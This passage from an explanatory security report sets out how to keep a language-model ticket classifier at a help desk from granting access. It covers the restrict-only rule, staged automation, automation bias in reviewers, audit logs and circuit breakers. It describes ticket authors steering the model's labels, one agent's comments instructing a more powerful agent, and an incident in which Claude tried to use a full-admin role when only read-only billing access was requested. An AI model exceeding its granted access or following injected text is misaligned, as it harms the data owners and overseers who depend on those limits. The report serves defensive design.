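The fourth row is easy to overlook because the classifier never outputs "approve", but the desk treats the absence of an alarm as approval. In the last row, someone who has stolen a password would have a strong reason to submit a ticket claiming that the suspension was a mistake.

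Microsoft explains that in Entra, a second model can reassess a sign-in later, using more data, and close the risk if it classifies the sign-in as safe. Strictly, this breaks the rule because a model's output lifts a restriction. But it does little harm if it only removes a check that an earlier score added, because the user returns to the access in *D*. If an administrator has suspended the account, however, that suspension is now part of *D*, and a score shouldn't undo it.

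The main objection is that the rule can make sign-ins tedious. If a company has 10,000 sign-ins a day and a second factor takes 20 seconds, asking for it every time uses almost 56 hours of employees' time a day. NIST warns that repeatedly challenging people for normal behaviour makes a system hard to use. The company can save some of this time by deciding which resources need a second factor. It may accept a password alone for the canteen menu and always require a second factor for payroll, without using a score to decide.

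### Datadog's detector of malicious code

*Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs*, by Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues, describes a classifier at Datadog that follows the restrict-only rule. A language model reads the changes in a pull request, along with details such as the author and type of repository, and classifies them as benign or malicious. A malicious verdict alerts security engineers, who investigate. A benign verdict grants nothing, and it can't have been the reason for merging a pull request, because the process described in the paper starts after developers have merged it.

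The program splits long changes into pieces and gives the whole change the most severe verdict that any piece receives. An attacker therefore can't hide one malicious passage among thousands of harmless lines, as might happen if the program averaged its results.

Lamb and colleagues report accuracy above 99.3% and a false-positive rate of 0.03%, which is three false alarms per 10,000 harmless changes. Datadog handles nearly 10,000 pull requests a week, so engineers would investigate about three false alarms a week. An early prototype had a false-positive rate above 10%, which would have produced about a thousand a week.

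The test set contained only hundreds of pull requests, too few to measure a false alarm rate of 0.03%. One false alarm among 900 harmless changes would be a rate of 0.11%. Even with no false alarms, a test would need about 10,000 harmless changes to rule out a rate above 0.03% with 95% confidence. The published rate may come from the several months when the tool ran in the background and security staff checked each alert.

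The accuracy figure also reveals little about missed attacks, because most changes are harmless. *Balanced accuracy* is more informative. It averages the share of malicious changes the detector catches and the share of harmless ones it clears, and Lamb and colleagues report that it was above 93.5%. If the detector cleared every harmless change, this would mean that it caught at least 87% of the malicious ones:

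2 × 93.5% − 100% = 87%.

So it could have missed up to 13% of the malicious changes in the test. It did catch every malicious commit from a set of known attacks on npm packages, but known attacks may be easier to recognise than new ones.

If 10 of the 10,000 changes in a week are malicious and the detector misses 13% of malicious ones, it would miss about one. If the verdict only raises an alarm, that change still has to get past Datadog's reviewers and other scanners. If Datadog instead merged every change with a benign verdict, the malicious change would enter the code without anyone reading it. The detector's errors would be the same, but a miss would now grant access. An attacker could also revise a rejected change and submit it again.

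In *From single pull requests to full software packages*, Doutre, Peronnet and colleagues describe a later version of the detector that has two stages. An inexpensive model screens each change, and a more capable model investigates the suspicious ones. The second model can look up the author's history, inspect other files and check dependencies. On 690 test changes, accuracy rose from 97.4% to 99.86%, as errors fell from about 18 to one. False alarms fell from 17 to none, so the remaining error must have been a missed attack.

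The capable model never examines a change that the inexpensive model clears, so it can correct false alarms but can't catch an attack that the inexpensive model missed. The team found that the inexpensive model had accepted web addresses resembling Datadog's as legitimate, so they added ordinary code that checks addresses against a list of likely imitations before the model decides.

The detector also examines software packages that Datadog or its customers use, and people check the ones it flags. It caught 95.5% of confirmed malicious packages in a curated set. If a company automatically installed every package the detector did not flag, it would install about one in 22 of the malicious packages in a similar set.

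### Language models that make the access decision

Some researchers have given the access decision to a language model. Zisad (2026), in *LLMAC*, trained the small model Mistral 7B to allow or refuse actions in a homework system. One of the system's policies permits grading only after at least two reviews. Al Mandalawi, Mohammed and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Aware Generative AI for Safe, Auditable Data Access Governance*, used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to check requests for company data against written policies and then approve them, deny them or set conditions. Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, had six models decide whether phone apps should get permissions such as access to the camera or contacts, and compared the models' decisions with 14,682 made by 307 people.

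| Study | What the model decides | Measured result | Does the requester's text reach the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zisad | Actions on homework, reviews and grades | 98.5% correct on synthetic requests | No, the records contain structured fields |
| Al Mandalawi and colleagues | Access to company data | 10 of 14 correct, rising to 13 after fixed rules | Yes, including the stated purpose |
| Groschupp and colleagues | Phone permissions | 75% to 86% agreement with the majority of people | In some tasks, the app's reason for asking |

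The result in Zisad is less impressive than it looks, because a program calculated the correct answers by applying the policies to each request. That program was right every time by definition, whereas a model that is 98.5% accurate would make 150 mistakes in 10,000 requests. The model's plain-language explanations may be useful, but a company could let ordinary code decide and use the model only to explain the decisions.

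The comparison with traditional access control is also questionable. The role-based system scored only 14.5%, although each decision had two possible answers. Reversing every answer would have raised its score to 85.5%, so the low score probably reflects how the comparison was set up more than the limits of role-based access.

In Al Mandalawi and colleagues' test, policy required the system to deny five of the 14 requests. The model denied two and offered conditional access for the other three, including a request for profit margins from someone without clearance. Fixed rules then changed all three to denials. One error remained, a request the model approved outright when it should have set conditions. The fixed rules didn't correct it because they only deny requests. With only 14 requests, the 95% confidence interval for the final score runs from 69% to 99%.

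Those fixed rules follow the restrict-only rule, but the model's "approve" still grants access. One of the fixed rules denies any request without a stated purpose, but a dishonest employee could invent one. The published algorithm also applies the fixed rules to the results of earlier stages, so they depend on how those stages obtained their information. For sensitive data, the company should treat the model's "approve" as a recommendation to the data's owner.

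Groschupp and colleagues included six permission requests that were clearly unnecessary. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 denied all six, but Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3 each allowed three. Some models allowed a request when the reason sounded plausible, such as a booking app needing the user's location because it offers a location-based service. The researchers assumed that apps don't try to trick the model, so their results don't show how often a determined attacker would succeed.

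It also casts doubt on using a model's confidence to decide which requests need a person. GPT-4o tended to be more confident when more people agreed with its decision (a correlation of 0.51), but for GPT-4.1 the correlation was about zero. A company that sends only low-confidence decisions to staff could lose most of the benefit of doing so when it changes models.

The participants' reactions offer some support for using models to restrict access. When a model denied something a participant had initially allowed, participants accepted its decision in about 60% of responses. When it allowed something they had denied, they accepted its decision in only 27%. But these people were deciding about their own phones, so they could delegate the choice. The contractor at the desk doesn't own the payroll records, so they can't delegate the decision about them to a model.

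The rule also applies to *access reviews*, in which managers periodically confirm that people still need their access. A model might recommend removing a role that an employee has not used for months, and the manager could check with the employee. But if the software automatically renews every role the model recommends keeping, the recommendation extends access that would otherwise have ended, and an employee who can write the justification could influence their own renewal. The role's owner should decide whether to renew it, and the software should let the role expire if nobody does.

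### Wrong restrictions and deliberate lockouts

A restriction can still do considerable harm. If the company with 10,000 daily sign-ins wrongly flags 1% of them, 100 people a day face an extra obstacle. If each spends 20 seconds entering a second factor, they lose about 33 minutes in total, but a 15-minute call to the help desk would raise that to 25 hours. The company should therefore use the mildest effective restriction when the evidence is uncertain.

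Microsoft's *Common Conditional Access policy* explains that requiring a second factor for a risky sign-in blocks users who have not registered one. Registering everyone beforehand avoids this. Microsoft also says its detection of suspicious session tokens is more likely than normal to produce false positives at low and medium risk.

An access policy's effects can change without the company editing it. A July update described by Microsoft (2026) combines signals from several security products, which can raise users from medium to high risk and automatically trigger existing policies. Combining the signals may detect attacks that the separate products would miss. A company that blocks high-risk users should still check how many more people it now blocks and whether those people are real threats.

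Attackers can also use restrictions against other people. Suppose the contractor writes that a manager's account has been hacked, the triage model labels the ticket "account compromise", and a program suspends the account. The restrict-only rule permits this because the label reduced access. But under Buckley and Schroeder de Witt's definition, it is privilege escalation, because the contractor had no permission to suspend that account. The desk has to apply both rules, so a label can delay the ticket author's own request, but restricting someone else's account requires authority over it.

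The desk could respond to the contractor's ticket by asking the manager for a second factor or alerting a technician who has authority to suspend accounts. Waiting for the technician might give a real intruder more time. For especially powerful accounts, the company could decide in advance that any employee may trigger a 15-minute hold, much as anyone may use a fire alarm. The contractor would then be allowed to trigger the hold, but not to extend it or trigger another right after it.

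People also need a way to challenge a restriction. The desk should tell them what it has restricted and who can review the decision, and the reviewer should examine the underlying evidence. Sending the appeal back through the triage model would probably repeat the original mistake, and would give an attacker another chance to get a favourable label. In Entra, some users can clear the risk themselves by completing a second factor or a secure password change, which reduces the number of appeals.

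Restrictions that expire can help people who never appeal. According to Microsoft, Entra clears a low user risk after six months if the risk has not risen. Medium and high risks remain until the user satisfies a risk policy or an administrator dismisses them. The desk can likewise set an end date when it imposes a restriction, if a person chose the duration in advance and the triage model can't shorten it. But some problems don't go away with time. A leaked password is still dangerous after six months, so a restriction imposed because of one should stay until the user changes the password.

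## Adding automation in stages

The help desk can automate its response to each of the triage model's labels separately. It can first show a label to staff as a suggestion, then let programs act on it once there is evidence that the next step is safe. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, distinguishes a system's *agency* (the actions it may take) from its *autonomy* (how far it can take them without a person's approval). Moving a label to a later stage increases one or both, so each move needs its own justification.

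### The six stages

| Stage | Human check that disappears | What someone who steers the label gets | How quickly the desk can undo it | What the desk must show first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The model suggests labels | None, though staff may read tickets less carefully | A chance to mislead a member of staff | At once, since nothing has changed | No program reads the suggestions |
| 2. The model applies labels | A person confirming each label | A wrong label, and whatever existing programs do with it | Minutes | A complete trace, in which this label doesn't affect access |
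| 3. The model assigns tickets | A dispatcher choosing the team | Another team can read the ticket | Minutes to reassign it, but people keep what they have read or downloaded | Sensitive attachments stay hidden until a person confirms the team |
| 4. A label starts reversible changes that the requester already qualifies for | A technician carrying out the request | A change the requester could have had anyway | Minutes | The policy check passes the test with the worst possible output, and the undo works |
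| 5. A label starts new grants | A technician reading the request before the owner sees it | A request in the owner's queue, but no role unless the owner approves | Minutes to remove a role, but copied data stays copied | Owners catch planted bad requests, and expiry and logging work |
| 6. The output triggers other agents | A person reading one program's output before another acts on it | Anything the receiving agents will do for that ticket | Perhaps days, because someone must first find every action | Each agent has narrow permissions and receives the record of authors, and one switch stops them all |

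Each stage covers one action for one label. The desk could let the model assign hardware tickets while a person still assigns payroll tickets. AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* likewise recommends expanding autonomy for specific operations or workflows. *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* (Huang, 2025) summarises a coarser AWS scheme that puts whole systems into four scopes, from read-only systems that a person starts to systems with full agency. Placing the whole desk in one scope would hide the difference between its hardware and payroll labels.

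*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes a system at the first stage, in a centre where analysts investigate security alerts. An AI assistant gathered evidence from several systems and drafted reports, and the analysts made the final decision. Two researchers who worked in the centre first used the assistant for their own triage, revising it until they were comfortable closing tickets based on its output. They then offered it to experienced analysts for the last four months of the study, briefing them on its limitations and letting them choose whether to use it. The desk could sensibly introduce its model to staff in the same order. But feeling comfortable with the model is weak evidence that it is ready, because people can also become comfortable when they stop checking its output.

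At stage four, someone in finance might request a software licence that its owner has already approved for everyone in the department. The policy check confirms the requester's department from the personnel record, so the model's label affects only which permitted change starts, and when. The change should apply only to the account that submitted the ticket, because otherwise a contractor could have a colleague's licence cancelled. The desk should also call a change reversible only if undoing it ends its effects. Cancelling a licence does that, but removing someone from a shared folder doesn't retrieve the files they copied.

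At stage five, the payroll owner still has to approve access to payroll, but a technician no longer reads the request first. That technician might have noticed that the same contractor had asked three times that afternoon.

Stage six is the hardest to contain. Google found that its triage agent's comments could instruct a more powerful agent. AWS recommends using one agent to coordinate trusted actions and another, with read-only access, to read untrusted content. AWS's *Agentic security* also advises against combining sensitive data, untrusted text and outside communication in one component, as happened in the GitLost leak. Splitting these among three agents achieves little if each agent follows the others' messages. An agent that receives "payroll reader, approved" should look up the approval rather than trust the message.

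The desk can stop at any stage. Only 50 of its 1,000 daily tickets ask for access, so it probably gets most of the time savings from sorting and assigning the other 950.

### How a routing hint becomes a grant

Suppose the triage model starts applying the category "new starter" in March, and the only program that reads it sends a welcome email. In May, the facilities team adds a program that orders a building pass for the ticket's author. In July, the team that manages accounts wants new employees to have their folders on the first morning, so it adds a rule that gives the ticket's author the standard employee roles.

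A contractor who steered the model's choice of label in March would have received an email, but in July the same ticket gets them a building pass and an employee's access. The model hasn't changed, so testing it again would not reveal the added risk. The accounts team may not know that a model sets the category. If a clerk in the personnel department used to set it, the team might reasonably have treated it as a fact from that department.

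The desk therefore can't approve a label permanently, because connecting a new reader may move the label to a later stage. The desk should review each new connection as if it were introducing that stage for the first time, repeating the trace and the worst-output test with the reader connected.

A written rule to this effect is easy to forget, and some teams may never hear of it. The desk can enforce the rule by giving each reader its own credential for fetching labels, issued only after the review. It can also name the field "unverified category", so that anyone who writes a rule that uses it sees the warning. Neither measure catches a program that gets the labels secondhand, for example from the monthly report, so the desk still has to repeat the trace.

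### Which actions should go to a person

In September 2026, security specialists from AWS and the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, published guidance for companies that already run agents. According to Help Net Security's summary, *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*, high-impact actions should go to a person whatever the confidence score, while low-impact actions can run unattended if confidence is high. A policy engine outside the model should check every tool call and refuse any that no rule allows.

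This guidance would forbid the desk's original provisioning rule, which skipped the reviewer when the score was high. A person would review a payroll grant even if the model's confidence score were 99.9%. The guidance on low-impact actions needs more care, because an attacker who can steer a label can usually steer the score too. An unattended action is safe because its impact is low. The desk should list each action's impact in a table that a person maintains and, under the restrict-only rule, use a low score only to send more tickets to staff.

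AWS's four principles are more flexible about the long term. They require human decisions for high-consequence operations at first, then allow a move to after-the-fact review and eventually to full autonomy if the evidence supports it. Some limits stay permanent because an error would be unacceptable. The desk should treat the payroll owner's approval as one of these limits, because neither the model nor a technician has the owner's authority over payroll.

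Both sets of advice depend on people paying attention. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that sending every action to reviewers leads them to approve without scrutiny, and recommends pausing for review only when human judgement can change the decision.

### How often reviewers miss a model's mistakes

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without checking it independently. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) describes how Microsoft tested for this bias in a randomised trial of its own agent, which triages emails that employees report as phishing. In the trial, 167 professional security analysts each classified 25 real emails as malicious or harmless. Of these analysts, 56 saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, and a control group of 52 worked without the agent. The other 59 received the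 emails in the agent's order, with the ones it judged malicious first, but didn't know that an agent was involved.

The agent had classified all the emails in the collection correctly, so Bono planted errors. Each analyst's queue contained one malicious email with a false "harmless" verdict and one harmless email with a false "malicious" verdict. Analysts who saw the false "harmless" verdict missed the malicious email 46% of the time, compared with 17% in the control group. The false "malicious" verdict made little difference. Analysts who saw it misclassified the harmless email 54% of the time, compared with 48% in the control group.

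The analysts therefore didn't copy every verdict. They spent about 50% longer than the control group on malicious emails, but became less careful when the agent's verdict was reassuring. At the help desk, the reassuring verdict is a recommendation to grant a role, so owners will probably check those recommendations least carefully, even though mistakes there would do the most harm.

Bono concludes that analysts add little by reviewing the agent's "harmless" verdicts, so the agent should close those reports itself. That may make sense for phishing reports if the agent is accurate enough, but the same policy for access requests would grant every role the model recommends.

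Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports worse results from a larger experiment. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, normally asks permission before running a command. In a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, the research vendor replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

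Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the classifier the default. The testers had no projects of their own at risk, so a payroll owner has more reason to be careful than they did. But the drop over a session fits what others describe. In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*, Amazon's Eric Brandwine compares it to nurses who stop responding to alarms after weeks of false ones.

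Anthropic's result supports putting a classifier in front of the payroll owner to hold back suspicious requests, but not replacing the owner with one. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed, so they would have added very little as a second check. However, a Claude Code user generally has the right to run the command, and decides at the prompt whether running it is wise. A payroll request also needs the owner's consent, which a classifier can't give.

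Training doesn't remove automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Those who received recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received unaltered recommendations.

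Experience helps people somewhat in resisting wrong suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers.

Labelling an output as AI-generated may itself discourage people from correcting it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed education experts identical student work with a deliberately inaccurate score, attributed to either a person or an AI system. Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* reports that the participants, more than 1,300 teachers in Greece, were more likely to accept an unfairly harsh grade if they thought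 AI had assigned it.

### What the approver should see

These experiments differ from access approval in many ways, but they suggest that the desk's approval page should show the payroll owner facts from the company's records and make clear which statements come only from the ticket. For the contractor who claims to have moved to finance, the page might look like this:

| What the payroll owner sees | Where it comes from |
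|---|---|
| Grant "payroll reader" to this account until 31 March | The exact request that the provisioning program will carry out |
| Department: network support | Personnel record |
| Contract ends: 28 February | Contract record |
| Roles already held: network tools, shared calendar | Provisioning program |
| Author of the ticket: the contractor | Login session and record of authors |
| "I moved to finance on Monday" | The ticket, unverified |

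The owner can see at once that the ticket contradicts the personnel record and that the role would outlast the contract. A summary such as "new finance team member needs payroll access" would hide both problems, even if it were true to the ticket.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this design. In its experiment, contextual information improved professional radiologists' performance, but AI predictions did not on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight, which is the opposite of automation bias, so people don't always defer to a model. They also treated the predictions as independent of their own information. The payroll owner could make the same mistake by counting the claim about finance as two pieces of evidence because it appears in both the ticket and the model's summary.

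Longer explanations from the model are unlikely to help. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more when an output is harder to verify, and that explanations sometimes increase their trust in wrong recommendations. Putting the personnel record beside the ticket's claim makes the claim easier to verify.

The page also has to show the owner the exact action. In one incident inside Anthropic, someone asked Claude for read-only billing access, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. The classifier caught the mismatch, but an owner who saw only the words "billing access" would have had no reason to object.

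In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check supposedly AI-extracted emissions figures against tables from company reports. The workers caught 82% of the errors that changed digits and about 77% of those that took a figure from the wrong year or category, but just 31% of those they could recognise only by applying the task's written rules. An owner might similarly notice a strange role name but overlook that the role requires privacy training. The policy check should therefore apply such rules first and refuse any request that breaks them before it reaches the owner.

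In the same experiment, workers who had to enter the right value whenever they rejected a figure rejected fewer figures. Their overall accuracy didn't suffer, because they also rejected fewer correct figures. At the desk, though, the two kinds of error aren't equally harmful, since wrongly refusing a request causes a delay and wrongly approving one opens the salary records. Refusing should therefore take no more effort than approving, and the owner shouldn't have to justify a refusal in writing. A bonus for the most accurate workers had no meaningful effect, so the desk shouldn't expect much from rewarding careful approvals.

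Warnings can help when they concern the specific case. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians evaluated six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained serious errors in three of the cases. Half the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light rating each recommendation, based on ratings by three other models. That half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). At the desk, the other models would read the same contractor's text, so an attacker might steer them too. A warning from ordinary code, triggered when the ticket and the personnel record disagree, would be more dependable.

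### Fifty requests a day, and five hundred

Owners spend 100 minutes a day on 50 access requests, or two minutes each, which is a realistic time for a proper check. The analysts in Bono's study took about 50 to 57 minutes for 25 emails, or just over two minutes each (the paper's table labels the times as seconds, but they are consistent only as minutes).

At two minutes each, 500 requests would take 1,000 minutes a day. If the owners still had only 100 minutes in total, they would have 12 seconds per request, hardly enough to read the approval page. With ten owners sharing the work equally, each would go from 5 requests a day to 50, about where Anthropic's testers had become least attentive. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites research on aviation, medicine and the military which found that people are especially likely to skip independent checks under heavy mental load.

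Wrong approvals can therefore grow much faster than the number of requests. As a made-up example, suppose 2% of requests should be refused, and owners catch 90% of these when they have time but only 60% when they rush. At 50 requests a day, the owners would wrongly approve one every ten working days. At 500, they would wrongly approve four a day, or 40 times as many.

Adding approvers helps only if they have authority over the system. Reducing the number of decisions is usually better. If 400 of the 500 requests meet conditions an owner has set in advance, they can move to stage four, and the remaining 100 take 200 minutes. Requests that the records rule out shouldn't reach an owner. If an owner doesn't answer within a day, the request should go to the deputy, and lapse if the deputy doesn't answer either.

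### What agreement between staff and the model proves

AWS recommends recording what the agent recommended, what the person decided and what happened, then expanding the agent's autonomy after sustained alignment. The desk should keep this record, but it can't treat the rate of agreement as a measure of accuracy, because part of that agreement is automation bias. In Bono's trial, showing analysts a "harmless" verdict raised their agreement with it from 65% to 86% when the verdict was correct, and from 17% to 46% when it was false.

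The desk can get better evidence by hiding the recommendation for a random sample of tickets until the person has decided. It can also plant test requests that an owner should refuse, much as Anthropic's vendor did. These requests would use an account that can't receive the role. Owners should know that some requests are tests, but not which ones.

Evidence about sensitive actions accumulates slowly because they are rare. The SANS and AWS guidance recommends collecting at least 30 days of data before tuning the rules that detect unusual behaviour, starting with the riskiest agents. In that time, the desk receives 30,000 tickets and 1,500 access requests. If one access request in 50 concerns payroll, only 30 do. Even if the model got all 30 right, its error rate on payroll requests could be as high as 9.5%. The sample would also contain few, if any, attempts to steer the model's label.

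### One persistent attacker

Expiry dates and policy checks reduce different parts of the damage. A calculation illustrates this for one contractor who wants the payroll reader role, under the following assumptions.

- The contractor submits ten tickets a day, evenly spaced, for 90 days, which makes 900 tickets.
- Each ticket has a 1% chance of producing the label and the high confidence score that trigger a grant, independently of the others.
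- Nobody notices the attempts or the access until a review on day 90.
- A grant without an expiry date lasts until that review. Otherwise it lasts one hour.
- The policy check requires a finance record and the payroll owner's approval. The contractor has neither and can't forge them, and every grant goes through the check.

The table's last column replaces the 1% with 100%, for a contractor who openly asks for the role.

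| How the desk handles grants | Chance of at least one grant at 1% per ticket | Expected hours of access at 1% per ticket | Hours of access if every ticket works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic, until the review | Over 99.9% | About 1,920 | 2,160 |
| Automatic, for one hour | Over 99.9% | 9 | 900 |
| Only after the policy check | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With permanent grants, the first success comes on average at the hundredth ticket, on day 10, and leaves about 80 days of access. With one-hour grants, the contractor can expect nine successes in 900 tickets, or nine hours of access. Expiry reduces the total access time by more than 99%, but doesn't reduce the chance of getting in. If exporting every salary takes ten minutes, the first hour is enough. Expiry protects better against someone who wants continuing access, for example to see each month's new figures.

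The zeros depend on the last assumption, which fails if the owner can be fooled. Suppose the contractor really works in finance but still shouldn't have the role, and the payroll owner wrongly approves one such request in 1,000. If the owner judged all 900 tickets independently, the chance of at least one wrong approval would be 59%. A real owner would probably notice so many requests, but they could be spread across several accounts. A limit of three payroll requests per person in 90 days would reduce the chance to 0.3%.

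When the system grants access automatically, a limit on tickets helps much less. If each ticket has a 1% chance of succeeding, allowing one a day instead of ten lowers the chance of at least one success over 90 days to about 60%. The limit doesn't lower the chance at all for someone who openly asks for access.

### Limits and expiry dates

The desk should set limits by person, since one person may have several accounts. It should count a reply or edit as a new attempt if it makes the model run again. The limit might start at three role requests a month, with any more going to a technician rather than being refused, because a new employee may legitimately need five. A second limit on total payroll grants per day would catch an attacker who uses many accounts.

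Every grant should end automatically. An hour suits a one-off task, such as correcting a salary record, while ordinary work may need 90 days. Renewal should require the same approval as the original grant, or a single mistake could last for years. When a grant expires, any system that copied the permission must remove it too. At the desk, the reporting tool copies the list of payroll readers each night, so a one-hour role active during the copy could allow salary exports until the following night. The desk should either exclude short grants from the copy or remove them from both systems at the same time.

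The accounts that run the automation need expiry dates too. In a 2026 SANS Institute survey, 74% of organisations said they run AI agents that need their own credentials, and 92% said they don't replace those credentials even every 90 days. Someone who steals such a credential could keep using it long after the access granted with it has expired.

### Logs that name the original author

A log that omits the ticket's author, as in the ServiceNow example, can't show who caused an access grant. In joint guidance on agents, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies in four other countries list such accountability gaps and privilege escalation among the risks of agents (CISA, 2026).

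For each action, the desk's log should record:

- everyone who wrote text that influenced the action, including the authors of attachments and pasted messages where the desk knows them
- the exact version of the ticket that the model read, and the version of the model and its instructions
- every label the model output
- the rule that allowed or refused the action, and the facts it used at that moment
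- the approver, the time, and the exact action they approved
- the account that carried out the action, and when its effect ends

The triage model and the provisioning program should be able to add entries to the audit logs but never change them. AWS compares letting them do so to letting employees edit their own audit logs, which no organisation would allow. The logs will contain private text from tickets, so the desk also has to limit who can read them.

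### Returning to the previous stage

Each automated action needs a switch that returns it to the previous stage without affecting the others. A technician should be able to use the switch without a meeting or a software release. When an automated action is off, requests should wait for a person and never be approved by default.

Some events should operate the switch automatically. Claude Code goes back to asking its user for approval after its classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. The SANS and AWS guidance recommends similar circuit breakers, which suspend an agent without human confirmation when it crosses a threshold. At the desk, one unauthorised grant should stop all automatic grants. Repeated refusals on one author's tickets should at first send only that author's tickets to staff. A new model version should return the affected labels to an earlier stage until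 the desk has repeated its tests.

Stopping new actions doesn't remove the access that earlier ones gave. For serious incidents, the guidance recommends simultaneously revoking credentials, ending sessions, blocking outgoing traffic, disabling tools, preserving the system's state, restricting data and recording more detail. The desk would also use its log to find and remove every grant made under the faulty rule.

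Going back to human review of every output will only create a backlog if the people who used to do it now have other work. The desk should decide beforehand who would take over and which tickets could wait, and practise the switch on an ordinary day every few months.

### Sampled audits

After the desk stops checking an action in advance, someone should still check a random sample afterwards. By the calculation used for steering tests, a sample of 300 actions is enough to detect a 1% error rate with about 95% confidence. Collecting that sample takes 30 working days at ten actions a day.

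An auditor who checks a random sample will find common errors but is likely to miss a single attack. One who reads one grant in ten has only a 10% chance of seeing the one that gave a contractor the salary records. The desk should therefore audit every grant of a sensitive role and a sample of the software licences. The auditor should be someone other than the approver, and should use the personnel record and the ticket to decide what should have happened before looking at the model's label.
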